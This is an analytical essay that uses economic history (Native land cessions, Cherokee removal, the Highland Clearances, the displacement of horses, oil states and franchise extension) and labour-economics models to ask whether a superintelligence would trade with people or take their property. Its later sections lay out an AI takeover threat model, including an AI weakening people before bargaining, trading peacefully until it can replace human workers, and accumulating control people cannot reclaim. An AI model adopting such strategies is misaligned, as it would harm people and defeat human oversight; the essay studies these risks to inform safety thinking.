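Economists explain lawsuits by asking why two sides would pay for a trial when they could settle. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) applied the same reasoning to land disputes between tribes and settlers. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, each side first decides whether to press its claim or drop it, and early on tribes often dropped theirs when settlers moved in. If both sides press their claims, they can bargain or fight.

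Fighting is normally wasteful, as Barnett argued in reply to Yudkowsky. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to each side, the settlers have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for it, and the war would cost each side 15. The settlers can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from war, so they will pay up to 55 for the land. The tribe can expect 40 − 15 = 25, so it will accept anything above that. Any price between 25 and 55 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

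The other rows of the table change one or two of these assumptions.

| Situation | Most the settlers will pay | Least the tribe will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides know the odds | 55 | 25 | Sale |
| The tribe thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning | 55 | 45 | Sale |
| Taxpayers elsewhere bear 12 of the settlers' 15 | 43 | 25 | Sale, probably at a lower price |
| Both of these changes | 43 | 45 | War |
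| The settlers have a 90 per cent chance, and both sides know it | 25 | 0 | Sale at a low price |

Poor information can therefore cause a war that neither side would have chosen if it had known the odds. War is also more likely when other people pay for the army, because settlers who bear little of the cost of fighting will offer less to avoid it. Anderson and McChesney also argued that professional soldiers gain promotions and larger budgets from war, even when the population as a whole loses.

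Greater military strength need not cause a war. If both sides correctly judge their odds of winning and keep their promises, greater strength mainly lowers the price of the land, as in the last row.

Unclear property rights make land harder to sell, because buyers will not pay much for it if other people may claim it. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* uses this to contrast the farming peoples of the East, whose neighbours recognised their land, with the peoples of the Plains, who followed the bison across huge areas. But many Native nations had well-understood boundaries and rules of ownership, and American officials created some of the confusion by buying land from people who had no authority to sell it.

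### Treaties, battles and the army

The numbers of treaties and battles broadly fit the model. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that in every decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles against them. Over the next three decades it fought more battles than it signed treaties, and after 1871 it signed no new treaties. By one count, federal troops fought 943 engagements with Native Americans between 1865 and 1898, or about 28 a year.

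Popular accounts of the research disagree about which army build-up increased the fighting. Reason magazine cites the army that the United States raised for the Mexican War in the 1840s, while The American Conservative cites the army that remained after the Civil War. The estimates are consistent with both accounts. According to the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, Anderson and McChesney found that the Mexican War army led to almost 12 more battles a year and the Civil War build-up to around 25 more, after accounting for population change and newly settled land.

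However, the United States had a standing army long before either war. Windisch (2018) traces its acceptance to 1791, when Native forces north of the Ohio destroyed an American army in the Battle of a Thousand Slain. *Military Learning and Adaptation Shaped by Social Context* (2018), a study of the army's campaigns from 1790 to 1890, argues that regular soldiers did more than militias to defeat Native Americans throughout the period. The army was therefore not new in the 1840s, but its size and reach changed.

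Having an army early on also did not necessarily make the government careless about war. In 1792, Jefferson complained that a war over a few illegal settlements would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He thought it cheaper and fairer to send troops against the settlers. The government was poor at the time, and several Native nations could beat its army in battle.

Another objection to the battle estimates is that governments send soldiers where they expect to fight. The army grew in the same years that the frontier reached the Plains and railway companies began building across them. After 1867, Congress cut the army by about half within a decade, but the wars continued. The subsidy to settlers probably did encourage fighting, but the historical evidence doesn't support estimates as precise as 12 and 25 battles.

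Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871 through a single sentence in a spending bill. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical article that draws on Anderson and McChesney, interprets this as Congress announcing that it no longer wanted peace. But the House and Senate were also in dispute, because only the Senate voted on treaties and members of the House resented having to fund agreements they had no part in making. The government still negotiated with tribes afterwards, but both houses now voted on the results as ordinary laws. Presidents also took land by executive order, without anyone's agreement.

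### What military strength did to the price

The United States paid some $800 million in all for Native land, or about 42 cents an acre across the 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous states, and many early prices were far lower. Pruitt reports that a treaty shortly before 1811 transferred land south of the Great Lakes for about two cents an acre. From 1820, the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land. Some of the difference covered surveying and the years of waiting for buyers, but these costs are unlikely to explain a sixtyfold increase.

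*The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a master's thesis supervised by Anderson, tested whether force affected treaty terms and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to reduce the price of land. The political scientist Arthur Spirling later analysed the wording of land agreements from 1784 to 1911 and found that they became harsher for Native nations over the nineteenth century. Both results fit the last row of the table, in which the stronger side still buys but pays much less.

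The law lowered prices too. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the government could acquire land from Native nations. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, argues that this stopped Americans from bidding against one another, so a tribe that disliked the government's offer could not look for a better one. Kades also describes a continuum of methods, rather than a choice between raid and trade, which officials combined to get land as cheaply as possible. These methods included hard bargaining, fraud and threats. On this account, officials bought land because wars were expensive, and would have been more brutal if brutality had cost less.

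*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) turns this criticism into a model. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, where violence includes threats and settling in ways that spread disease or cut off food. The Native people then decide how much to resist. After that, the settlers make an offer for the land, and if the Native people reject it, the two sides fight. In the model, settlers use violence before negotiating because it lets them pay less for the land, even when no war follows.

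The price also depends on how useful the payment is to the sellers. In a simplified version of the model that leaves out the costs of fighting, suppose a people value their land at 100 and have a 40 per cent chance of keeping it in a war. If each unit of the settlers' payment is worth only half a unit to them, they will demand 0.4 × 100 / 0.5 = 80. If they have come to depend on the settlers' goods and value the payment in full, they will accept 40. The debts Jefferson hoped for would have lowered the price in much the same way.

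In 1851, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota to the US government for $1,410,000, about six cents an acre. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that the government then failed to pay as promised. After a crop failure in 1862, the Santee went to war to recover their land and lost within weeks. The government hanged 38 prisoners and drove most of the Santee out of the state. By 1862, the Santee had the same commitment problem as Tlaxcala and Cortés's other allies, with no way to make the stronger side keep its word.

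### Cherokee removal

By the 1820s, the Cherokee in Georgia and neighbouring states had farms, mills, a written constitution and a newspaper. Some owned plantations and enslaved the people who worked them. Georgia's politicians wanted the land for white citizens, and wanted it more after prospectors found gold there. In 1830, Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, with a House vote of 102 to 97. The Act let the president offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the East, but it did not authorise anyone to move them by force.

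The Cherokee went to court, but in 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear their case because it considered them a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, it held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia kept enforcing them, and President Andrew Jackson did not stop it. In 1835, federal officials signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small group of Cherokee who had no authority to sell the nation's land. The treaty gave up all Cherokee land in the East in exchange for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. John Ross, the principal chief, sent the Senate a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838, soldiers rounded up the Cherokee who had refused to leave. Perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 Cherokee died in the camps or on the journey.

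This was formally a sale, and the Cherokee who signed had a reason to, since they expected Georgia to take the land whatever they did and $5 million was better than nothing. But in the theorem of comparative advantage, the alternative to trading is being left alone, and the threat had removed that alternative before the bargaining began. A treaty signed under threat leaves the sellers better off than a war would, but may still leave them far worse off than if the buyer had never come.

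The choice of comparison matters for Jones's argument. If any signed agreement counts as trade, the United States mostly traded with Native nations until the 1840s, but that method treats the Treaty of New Echota like any other treaty. In the 1830s, when treaties still far outnumbered battles, the government moved tens of thousands of people west, many of them under guard. The number of battles is therefore a much better measure of how often the weaker side fought back than of how safe it was.

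Resistance could make removal much harder. An old official tally on AccessGenealogy lists 3,926 soldiers for the operation against the Cherokee and 41,122 for the war against the Seminole, who fought from the Florida swamps for seven years. Most of the Seminole still lost their homes, but a few hundred stayed in Florida, and their descendants live there today.

The demand for land mattered too. In Michigan, where demand was lower than in Georgia, officials pressed the Native population of about 8,000 to move west in the late 1830s, but only 651 people went. By 1850, about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with savings from earlier treaty payments.

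### Whether Native labour was worth more than the land

Yudkowsky has remarked that the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more than their land. Removal from Georgia and the weaker pressure for removal in Michigan both fit this. But the Cherokee were productive farmers whose labour may well have been worth more than the land on many of their farms, and this would not have prevented their removal.

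Suppose a farm produces crops worth 100 a year, with 60 coming from the work and 40 from the land. A settler might gain 5 a year by trading with the Cherokee family that owns it. If he takes the farm, he must do the work himself or pay someone 60 to do it, but he keeps the other 40. He therefore gains more by taking the farm if the cost of force, spread over the years, is below 35 a year. The family's work is worth more than their land, but that doesn't protect them, because the settler can replace the work and gets little of its value through trade.

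Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds more widely than the remark suggests. The stronger side compares its gain from trade with the income it could get from the land after paying for replacement workers. Fur traders could not replace the hunters cheaply, so trading was worth more to them. Settlers who wanted farmland could replace Native farmers by working the land themselves or, in the South, by forcing enslaved people to work it. A superintelligence would be in the settlers' position if AI could do human work at low cost.

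Where settlers did want Native labour, they often used coercion to get it, as colonists had in Spanish America. A California law of 1850 allowed settlers to force Native people to work for them. After the Civil War, Grenville Dodge, the chief engineer of the Union Pacific Railroad, proposed making Plains Indians grade the track bed under army guard. The government rejected the idea and tried to clear the Plains Indians from the route.

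### Disease, bison, race and votes

Disease and the loss of game, as well as economic calculation, help explain what happened. Epidemics had killed much of the Native population before most settlers arrived, and they kept weakening nations that were trying to bargain or fight. In the Canadian Northwest, infections spread through the fur trade were the main cause of death from illness for 150 years, so even peaceful trade did great harm. Kades calls disease and the loss of game the settlers' natural allies. Settlers who moved close to Native land brought illness and thinned the game, which gave the land's owners less reason to stay. Land policies that encouraged compact settlement strengthened both effects.

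The loss of the bison deprived Native peoples on the Plains of food, clothing and shelter at once. A hide could sell for $3.50, and one hunter could kill more than a hundred animals a day. By 1882 the herds had almost vanished. General Philip Sheridan welcomed the slaughter as the only way to bring lasting peace. *Military Learning and Adaptation Shaped by Social Context* attributes Native defeats more to the army than to such pressure on food supplies. But hunger also helped the army, because hungry people find it harder to keep fighting.

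These causes change the figures in the seize-or-trade test more than they refute it. Disease and hunger lowered C by making it easier to win and keep control. A superintelligence might weaken people in other ways before negotiating with them, and would then appear to be trading peacefully.

Racial ideology is harder to fit into the test. General William Sherman, who directed much of the fighting against Native Americans after the Civil War, regarded them as an inferior race and spoke of exterminating those who resisted. Prejudice like this made officials willing to use methods they would not have used against white landowners. It also helps explain why the Cherokee lost their land even after adopting many of the institutions that Americans said they wanted them to have. A misaligned AI might have no such hatred, and in that respect the American record could make the danger look greater than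 it is. But people also took land because it was valuable, and people who admired the Cherokee bought their farms too.

Settlers could vote, while most Native people did not become citizens until the twentieth century, some as late as 1924. In 1807, Congress authorised the army to remove squatters, people who had settled illegally on public or Native land. By 1841, it had given squatters on public land a permanent right to buy 160 acres at the minimum price. In 1851, Native nations in California signed eighteen treaties giving up about 66.5 million acres in return for reservations of about 8.5 million. California's senators opposed the treaties because the reservations contained gold, and the Senate refused to ratify them. The California nations lost the land anyway and received no payment.

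In *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands*, Murtazashvili calls the result selective enforcement, in which a government protects some people's property while taking other people's. Nineteenth-century America had strong property law, which settlers could rely on to protect farms on land that the government had just taken from someone else. This history is relevant to Barnett's hope that AIs enforcing the law on one another would keep people safe.

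### How tribes recovered some rights

The treaties outlasted the wars, and the law of 1871 left existing ones in force. The National Archives' *American Indian Treaties* lists ratified agreements going back to 1722. In the twentieth century, tribes began to win court cases with these treaties. In 1974, a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in western Washington to up to half of the harvestable fish. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in breach of a treaty. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In 2020, the court held that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma still existed for purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never abolished it.

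The tribes won these cases while still too weak to fight the United States. They had written promises, and by then they also had citizenship, votes, lawyers and national organisations. Sympathetic outsiders helped too. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, activism that makes resistance easier leads the stronger side to use less violence and pay more for land. The government also obeyed its courts, which it had not done for the Cherokee after *Worcester*. Obeying them was easier once the country was rich and the rulings threatened few people's farms.

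All of this depended on institutions inside the stronger society. Americans disagreed about how to treat Native nations, and American law let those nations press their claims in court. Agreements with a superintelligence could help people in the same way only if it, or other AIs with power over it, had a lasting reason to honour them. Even with such institutions, Native Americans' income per head was about a third of the national average, according to 2008 figures that Murtazashvili cites. Their court victories brought them fishing rights, money and jurisdiction, but very little of the land.

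## Highland tenants, horses and work that AI can do

Other farmers replaced the Cherokee whose farms were taken by settlers, but landlords in the Scottish Highlands found that they could do without most of their farmers. In the Highland Clearances, mostly between 1750 and 1860, they evicted many thousands of tenants, usually to let the land to sheep farmers at a higher rent. A large sheep farm needed only a few shepherds. Landlords also could not keep the tenants in the valleys and put the most profitable breed, the Cheviot, on the hills, because these sheep had to spend the winter on the low ground where the tenants grew their crops.

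### The Sutherland estate

The estate of Elizabeth, Countess of Sutherland, in the far north of Scotland, is one of the best-documented cases. It had revenue of £38,655 between 1802 and 1807, and the family took nearly 60 per cent of it (Adam 1972, *Papers on Sutherland Estate Management 1802-1816*). In 1808, the estate's managers almost doubled the rents of Kildonan parish farms whose leases had run out. Before the Countess's family bought Strathy in 1813, an earlier owner had replaced eighteen families there, who together paid £185 a year, with one sheep farmer who paid £400. The National Library of Scotland's *1814-20* describes the tenants as "not very profitable" and the sheep runs as profitable.

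The first large sheep farm on the Sutherland estate displaced about 300 people in 1807. The estate's managers then evicted 430 families in 1814, 425 in 1819 and 522 in 1820. Eviction parties destroyed the houses' roof timbers, often by fire, so that nobody could move back in.

At Strathy, the landlord gained £215 a year by replacing the tenants. This sum did not count the food the tenants grew for themselves, although eighteen families lived on it. The state also backed the landlord, so C was low in the seize-or-trade test. Many Highlanders believed that members of a clan had a permanent right to rent land in its territory, but Scottish law never recognised this right, and landlords could call on sheriffs and sometimes soldiers to carry out evictions.

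Most of the evicted people did not go far at first. According to the estate's own figures for 1819, 68 per cent of the tenants became tenants elsewhere on the estate, 28 per cent moved to neighbouring estates or counties, and 2 per cent emigrated. Of the subtenants and squatters, 73 per cent resettled on the coast. The new plots there were often only about two acres. The managers kept them small so that people would have to earn money by fishing or working for wages.

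William Young, who managed the estate from 1811, predicted that people on the new plots would be "ten times more comfortable". Houston (1986), in *The Clearances in South-East Sutherland*, gives reasons to doubt this. In the parish of Creich, the population grew from 1,705 in 1755 to 2,582 in 1841, while the area of settled land shrank from 120 to 96 square kilometres, so density almost doubled, from 14 to 27 people per square kilometre. Famine had struck about once a decade before the Clearances, and returned to parts of the county in 1836 and the late 1840s.

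However, the tenants could still sell their work to someone else. Some went south each year for seasonal jobs, as Highlanders had done before the Clearances, and others joined the army, moved to industrial towns or sailed to North America. In 1810, Young hired men from Strathnaver to work on a new farm. They told him they had to look for work to survive, because people evicted to make way for a sheep farm had crowded in among them. The estate also tried to create jobs. Adam calculates that it spent more than £30,900 on a coal mine and related works at Brora, including a harbour and houses, with disappointing returns.

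The landlords' attitude to emigration changed with the value of labour. On the west coast and in the islands, many profited from kelp, a seaweed that workers gathered and burned to make an ingredient of soap and glass. While this industry was thriving, landlords wanted people to stay, and an act of 1803 made emigration more difficult. After the Napoleonic Wars, cheaper substitutes destroyed the kelp trade, and perhaps 25,000 to 40,000 people lost their seasonal work. Landlords began to encourage emigration, and between 1846 and 1856 they paid for almost 11,000 people to leave. Debt and the potato famine also gave them reasons to do this, but the change is what we would expect if they had wanted people mainly for their work.

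### The horse had nowhere else to work

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. By 1960, it had about 3 million, although the human population had grown from 100 million to 180 million. Tractors and trucks had taken over most of the ploughing and hauling. The economist Wassily Leontief later warned that machines might replace human workers in the same way.

Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work after tractors and trucks arrived. A tractor was far better than a horse at ploughing, but a truck was only slightly better at delivering milk, since a horse could learn the route and walk to the next house by itself. Some horses kept delivering milk for decades. But a job like this may not cover the cost of keeping the horse. Suppose its feed and stable cost $150 a year. If its work was worth $300 a year before tractors and its best remaining job is worth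 $100, its owner now loses $50 a year by keeping it. The horse still has a comparative advantage in that job, but the owner will sell it for meat or not breed another.

Horses also took up land that had a better use. Around 1915, about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. As their numbers fell, farmers planted other crops on that land. A superintelligence might likewise get more value from the land and energy that keep a person alive by using them to house and power machines.

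Optimists answer that engines were a near-perfect substitute for a horse's muscles, while people can learn new jobs and become more productive with better tools. People also own the machines and can spend the profits on one another's services. These differences helped workers through earlier waves of automation. But learning a new job won't help a displaced worker if AI can do it more cheaply, and people can't benefit from the machines' profits if they lose their property.

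The United States now has more than 6 million horses, about twice as many as in 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them rather than because they need the horses' labour. A superintelligence might similarly keep people alive because it cared about them, but that hope depends on its goals, and Jones's argument is supposed to work without it.

### From people to property

*AGI & War* applies the same change to relations between countries. It argues that countries are safe today because their people are valuable and hard to control. It predicts that AGI will remove this protection because nobody will pay a person much more than it costs to run an AI that does the same work. People will then get nearly all their income from property, which is easy to steal, so the winner of a war could take the most valuable things the loser had.

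In the post's example of the United States and Mexico, if the United States killed Mexico's population and destroyed its AI systems, it could run copies of its own AIs there instead. It would gain Mexico's natural resources and lose little trade, since the new AIs would produce about as much as the people and machines they replaced. Today, by contrast, losing a trading partner is one of the drawbacks of conquest.

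This argument applies even if AI is neither superintelligent nor misaligned, because a human government with obedient AGI would face the same incentives. *AGI & War* also predicts problems before AI can do everything, because automating large parts of the economy would shift the balance of trade between countries and could make them politically unstable.

The post claims that property is easy to steal, but this depends on the property. An invader can take an oilfield or a copper mine largely intact, but the owners of a chip factory could wreck it before they lost it, and it would be of little use without suppliers. The post also assumes that the stronger side can win a war with acceptable losses. That is reasonable for the United States against Mexico, but less so for a war between countries with nuclear weapons.

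### The seize-or-trade test with cheap labour

In the earlier example of the seize-or-trade test, force brought the stronger side 4 and trade brought it 30. Now suppose AI can do most human work. The weaker side's property, R, is worth 80 because AI can make more use of land and ore. Its people's work, L, is worth only 5. The stronger side can still capture 30 per cent of the value of that work, war still costs 40, and the gain from trade has fallen to 10. Force now yields

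80 + 0.3 × 5 − 40 = 41.5

which is more than four times the gain from trade. The other rows of the table change some of these figures.

| Case | Property (R) | Work (L) | Cost of force (C) | Gain from force | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 20 | 80 | 40 | 4 | 30 |
| AI does most work | 80 | 5 | 40 | 41.5 | 10 |
| AI does most work, war is costlier | 80 | 5 | 90 | −8.5 | 10 |
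| AI does most work, property gains no value | 20 | 5 | 40 | −18.5 | 10 |

If war costs 90, the stronger side goes back to trading. Any cost above 71.5 would be enough if the other figures in the second row stayed the same. Deterrence could therefore replace the protection that valuable work used to give.

The last row shows that cheap labour alone does not make conquest profitable in this example. It lowers the gain from trade, but also the amount a conqueror can extract from the population. Force becomes the better choice only if property is worth more than 48.5 or war becomes much cheaper. AI could bring about both changes, by finding new uses for land and by operating weapons. But someone who expects AI to make conquest profitable has to argue for at least one of them, as well as for a fall in the value of human work.

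### Wages when computing can replace a worker

Economists disagree about whether AGI would make human work nearly worthless. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of useful work if they have enough computing power. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q / α

where L is now the amount of human labour used for that work, Q is the computing power used for it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is 5, five units of computing power do as much as one worker.

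Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth. Energy production and logistics might be bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts might be supplementary. As computing power grows without limit, computers eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. People may still do some of it too, and they may do some supplementary work without computers.

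Comparative advantage would not prevent this, because computers would not specialise in some bottlenecks and leave the others to people. The supply of human labour is fixed, so work left to people would stop growing and hold back everything else. It would then be worth moving some computing power into that work. Restrepo points out that even in Ricardo's theory, a large enough country may produce both goods instead of specialising.

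Once computers can do the same work, a worker's value is the computing power they save, so their wage approaches what that computing power could produce elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each worker would take one unit of computing power, and each unit could produce $60,000 a year elsewhere. Each worker's wage would then approach $60,000 a year.

| Units of computing power | Total output | Wage | Labour share |
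|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $12 million | $60,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $60 million | $60,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $600 million | $60,000 | 1% |

The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, falls towards zero even though nobody takes a pay cut. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴ in total. At the higher figure for the brain, ten billion people would perform 10²⁸ operations a second. The labour share would drop to about 1 per cent when computers reached 10³⁰, far below their eventual limit.

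Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Otherwise, a representative group of them could do better by setting up a zone without AGI and producing things as before. Individual workers could still lose, because this result covers only total wages. If computing power is the main constraint, wages adjust gradually as it grows. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, and always does when it automates the last task a worker knows how to do.

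### Fixed land and subsistence wages

Restrepo accepts that the argument for a zone without AGI fails if production needs finite resources other than people and computing power, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. A farm that uses no AI still needs land, and its owner might earn more by leasing the land to a data centre.

*AGI & War* predicts much lower wages because it assumes that AIs will multiply until an extra one earns only its running costs. In Restrepo's basic model, each extra unit of computing power is as productive as the last, so nothing pushes wages down in this way. If land is fixed, however, each extra AI adds less than the one before. Suppose land and work each receive half of total income, and output rises with the square root of the number of workers, counting both people and equally productive AIs. If that number grows a hundredfold, output grows tenfold,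 the wage falls to a tenth of its old level, and the rent on each acre rises tenfold. A person who earned $60,000 now earns $6,000, and the land that grows their food costs ten times as much to rent.

The second worked example also favours seizure under these conditions, because property becomes more valuable while human work becomes cheaper. If AIs can keep multiplying until their pay barely covers electricity and hardware, human wages could fall below the cost of food.

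Restrepo thinks land and energy are unlikely to hold wages down so much, because AGI would help to increase the supply of both. Even if it did not, people's combined income from work and land would still rise, since they own the land. But this assumes that they can keep the land. In Restrepo's model, everyone is paid what their work or property adds to output and nobody takes anything by force, so the model can't be used to settle whether a stronger side would respect their ownership.

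High wages would not be enough to prevent seizure either. Suppose people's work is still worth 80, as in the first example, but AI has raised the value of their property from 20 to 200. With the other figures unchanged, the stronger side would gain 200 + 24 − 40 = 184 by force, compared with 30 from trade. It has more reason to attack than before, although nobody's wage has fallen.

### Physical work, checking and human-made goods

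In other models, people have a more lasting role. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes the assumption that computers can eventually do all work at a finite cost. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many things that are easy for people, such as handling objects and moving around, are harder for computers than things people find difficult, such as mathematics. If some essential physical work were impossible to automate, economic growth would make it more valuable, and under certain assumptions labour's share of income would settle above zero.

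Bara gives an example in which mental and physical work each account for half of income and computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year. AI can do all the mental work after 11.5 years, and the labour share falls to 50 per cent. Physical work lasts until about year 92, after which the labour share falls to zero. If computing power doubled every year and nothing else changed, these changes would come after about 3 and 27 years. Better algorithms could bring them sooner still. Only work that is impossible to automate, or a permanent limit on computing power, would keep the labour share above zero for good.

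Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to be the lasting bottleneck. As AI gets cheaper, the cost of doing a task falls quickly, but the cost of verifying the result depends on how much time and experience people have. This fits the early popularity of chatbots and image generators, whose output people can judge in seconds. A year of engineering work by thousands of AI agents is much harder to check.

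Catalini and colleagues do not think this automatically protects workers. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing it, so automating their jobs reduces the future supply of experts. Experts also help train their replacements when they record what they know. Companies may find it profitable to deploy AI without proper checks, because other people bear part of the risk.

Human checking would be even weaker protection against a misaligned superintelligence. People check an AI's work to find out whether it did what they wanted, and an AI that did not care what they wanted would have no reason to employ them for this. It might still need an independent check for mistakes, but another AI could probably do that. Physical work is different because any agent that needs a power line repaired has to find someone or something that can repair it.

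Matthew Barnett has also pointed to continuing demand for goods made by people and to limits on copying AIs. Chess supports the first point, since computers have beaten the best human players for decades but audiences still follow human tournaments. Such demand could keep many people employed as long as other people have money to spend. But it gives a superintelligence a reason to trade with people only if it too values human-made goods, or wants something from the people who buy them.

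Second, an AI cannot run more copies of itself than its chips and electricity allow. Like the scarcity of machines in the discussion of Thompson's games, this limit could delay the replacement of workers for a long time, but it would not prevent it if the AI could keep building chips and power stations.

### How far substitution has gone

Machines now do most of the tasks people did in 1800, but workers have continued to receive roughly half or more of national income. Automation made goods cheaper, which left people with more to spend on other things, and it created new kinds of work. This record is the best historical evidence against predicting that workers' share will fall to zero, but its relevance to AGI is limited because earlier machines could not do the new jobs they helped create.

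More recently, the labour share in the United States fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, according to official data cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). This fall came before the current generation of AI, so it must have had other causes. Economists have suggested older kinds of automation, globalisation, weaker trade unions and the growth of dominant companies.

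Average pay can rise even when labour's share of output falls. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60 to 50 per cent while output per worker rises from $100,000 to $130,000, the average wage rises from $60,000 to $65,000. Autor and Kausik estimate that the decline in the labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Their result applies to competitive markets. If the labour share falls because companies face less competition, wages can fall too.

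Employment data can show more directly which workers AI is replacing. In a 2025 study that Autor and Kausik cite, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other jobs, while older workers in the same jobs fared better. This suggests that AI can already substitute for some inexperienced workers, though higher interest rates and a slump in hiring by technology companies may explain part of the difference.

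AI is therefore still far from replacing human labour in general, but if that changes, there may be little warning in the figures on jobs and pay. The number of American horses was close to its peak around 1915, seven years after Ford started selling the Model T. Horses were still useful for most farm work then, and their numbers fell rapidly when tractors became cheap and reliable enough to do that work.

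### Power first or replacement first

The danger from a superintelligence also depends on which it can do first, overpower people or replace their work. The table's figures for property, work and trade come from the two worked examples. The cost of force is 10 when the AI is powerful enough to win easily and 90 when it is not.

| Situation | Property (R) | Work (L) | Cost of force (C) | Gain from force | Gain from trade |
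|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has power but still needs workers | 20 | 80 | 10 | 34 | 30 |
| AI can replace workers but lacks power | 80 | 5 | 90 | −8.5 | 10 |
| AI has power and can replace workers | 80 | 5 | 10 | 71.5 | 10 |

In the first row, the AI gains slightly more by force than by trade, but 24 of its gain from force comes from human work. If it killed the workers and took only their property, it would gain 10, less than it could get by trading. It therefore has a reason to keep people alive and may have a reason to coerce them, as Germany did in France and Spain did at Potosí. The workers would have some bargaining power, since they could refuse to run the power stations and chip factories that the AI depended on. An AI that could watch everyone closely might be able to overcome this resistance.

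This protection would end once the AI could replace them, and by then they might have no other protection. Highland tenants were in a similar position, because their landlords had the legal power to remove them long before large-scale eviction began. Clan chiefs had once needed tenants as soldiers, and later landlords needed their rent. The government suppressed the clans' military power after their defeat at Culloden in 1746, and sheep farmers then offered more rent than the tenants could pay. These changes gave landlords a reason to carry out the Clearances, using power they already had.

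If AI could replace workers while people still controlled governments, armies and power supplies, people would lose income and the ability to strike. They could still use their control to tax AI companies, spread ownership more widely and restrict what AI systems could do. People who owned little would depend on governments that no longer needed their work. People might also give AI more and more control over the economy and the armed forces because it was useful, until they could no longer take that control back.

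Bara's model suggests that power could come first if AI became much better than people at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks while robots still couldn't do some essential physical work. A patient superintelligence in that position could trade peacefully until it had built the machines it needed. People could not tell from its behaviour in the meantime whether it would go on trading afterwards, because even an AI that planned to replace them would need their work until then.

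## Oil states and the spread of the vote

Rulers have often depended on people they could overpower. In 1830, the British government had an army and could hang rioters, and at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Over the next century, Britain and most of western Europe gave the vote to nearly all men and, in many countries, to women, and then taxed the rich more heavily to pay for schools and welfare. If rulers shared power out of kindness, this history is encouraging for any weaker side. But if they did it because they feared revolt or needed soldiers and workers, AI could remove those reasons. States that rely on oil revenue give some idea of how governments behave when they need their people less.

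### Why elites extended the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. The poor can threaten an elite only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. An elite in danger can promise to share its wealth, but it has no reason to keep that promise once the danger passes. The vote solves this commitment problem by letting the poor set taxes in calm years too.

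Suppose a poor family earns 50 a year and the elite can transfer at most 20 more. A revolution would bring the family 65 a year, since fighting destroys some of the country's wealth. With the vote, the family would get 70 every year and would not revolt. If the elite keeps power, it pays only in years when a revolt is possible. When such a year comes, the elite's offer is worth as much to the family as a steady yearly income of

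50 + 20 × [1 − δ(1 − q)]

where δ is the discount factor and q is the chance that a revolt will be possible in any later year. If δ is 0.9 and q is 0.2, this comes to 55.6, so the family prefers revolution and the elite has to extend the vote. If q is 0.8, it comes to 66.4, and handouts are enough.

A poor population that is always dangerous is therefore less likely to get the vote than one that is dangerous only now and then. Acemoglu and Robinson use this odd result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state long before it got full democracy.

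In the model, an elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it. But in 1850, two years after a revolution, France took the vote from 2.8 million men. Granting the vote is a reliable promise only while the elite would lose more than it would gain by withdrawing it.

Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". But riots at home are poor evidence that fear of revolution led rulers to extend the vote, because a weak government or a bad harvest could cause both riots and reform. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) looked at revolutions abroad instead. A Danish king had no influence over whether Parisians revolted, but news from Paris could frighten him. In 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938, one more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe raised the share of the potential electorate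 with the vote by just under 2 percentage points. If the extra threat lasted year after year, the effect would build up to around 33 points. News of a revolution could also inspire local reformers, so fear may not explain the whole effect.

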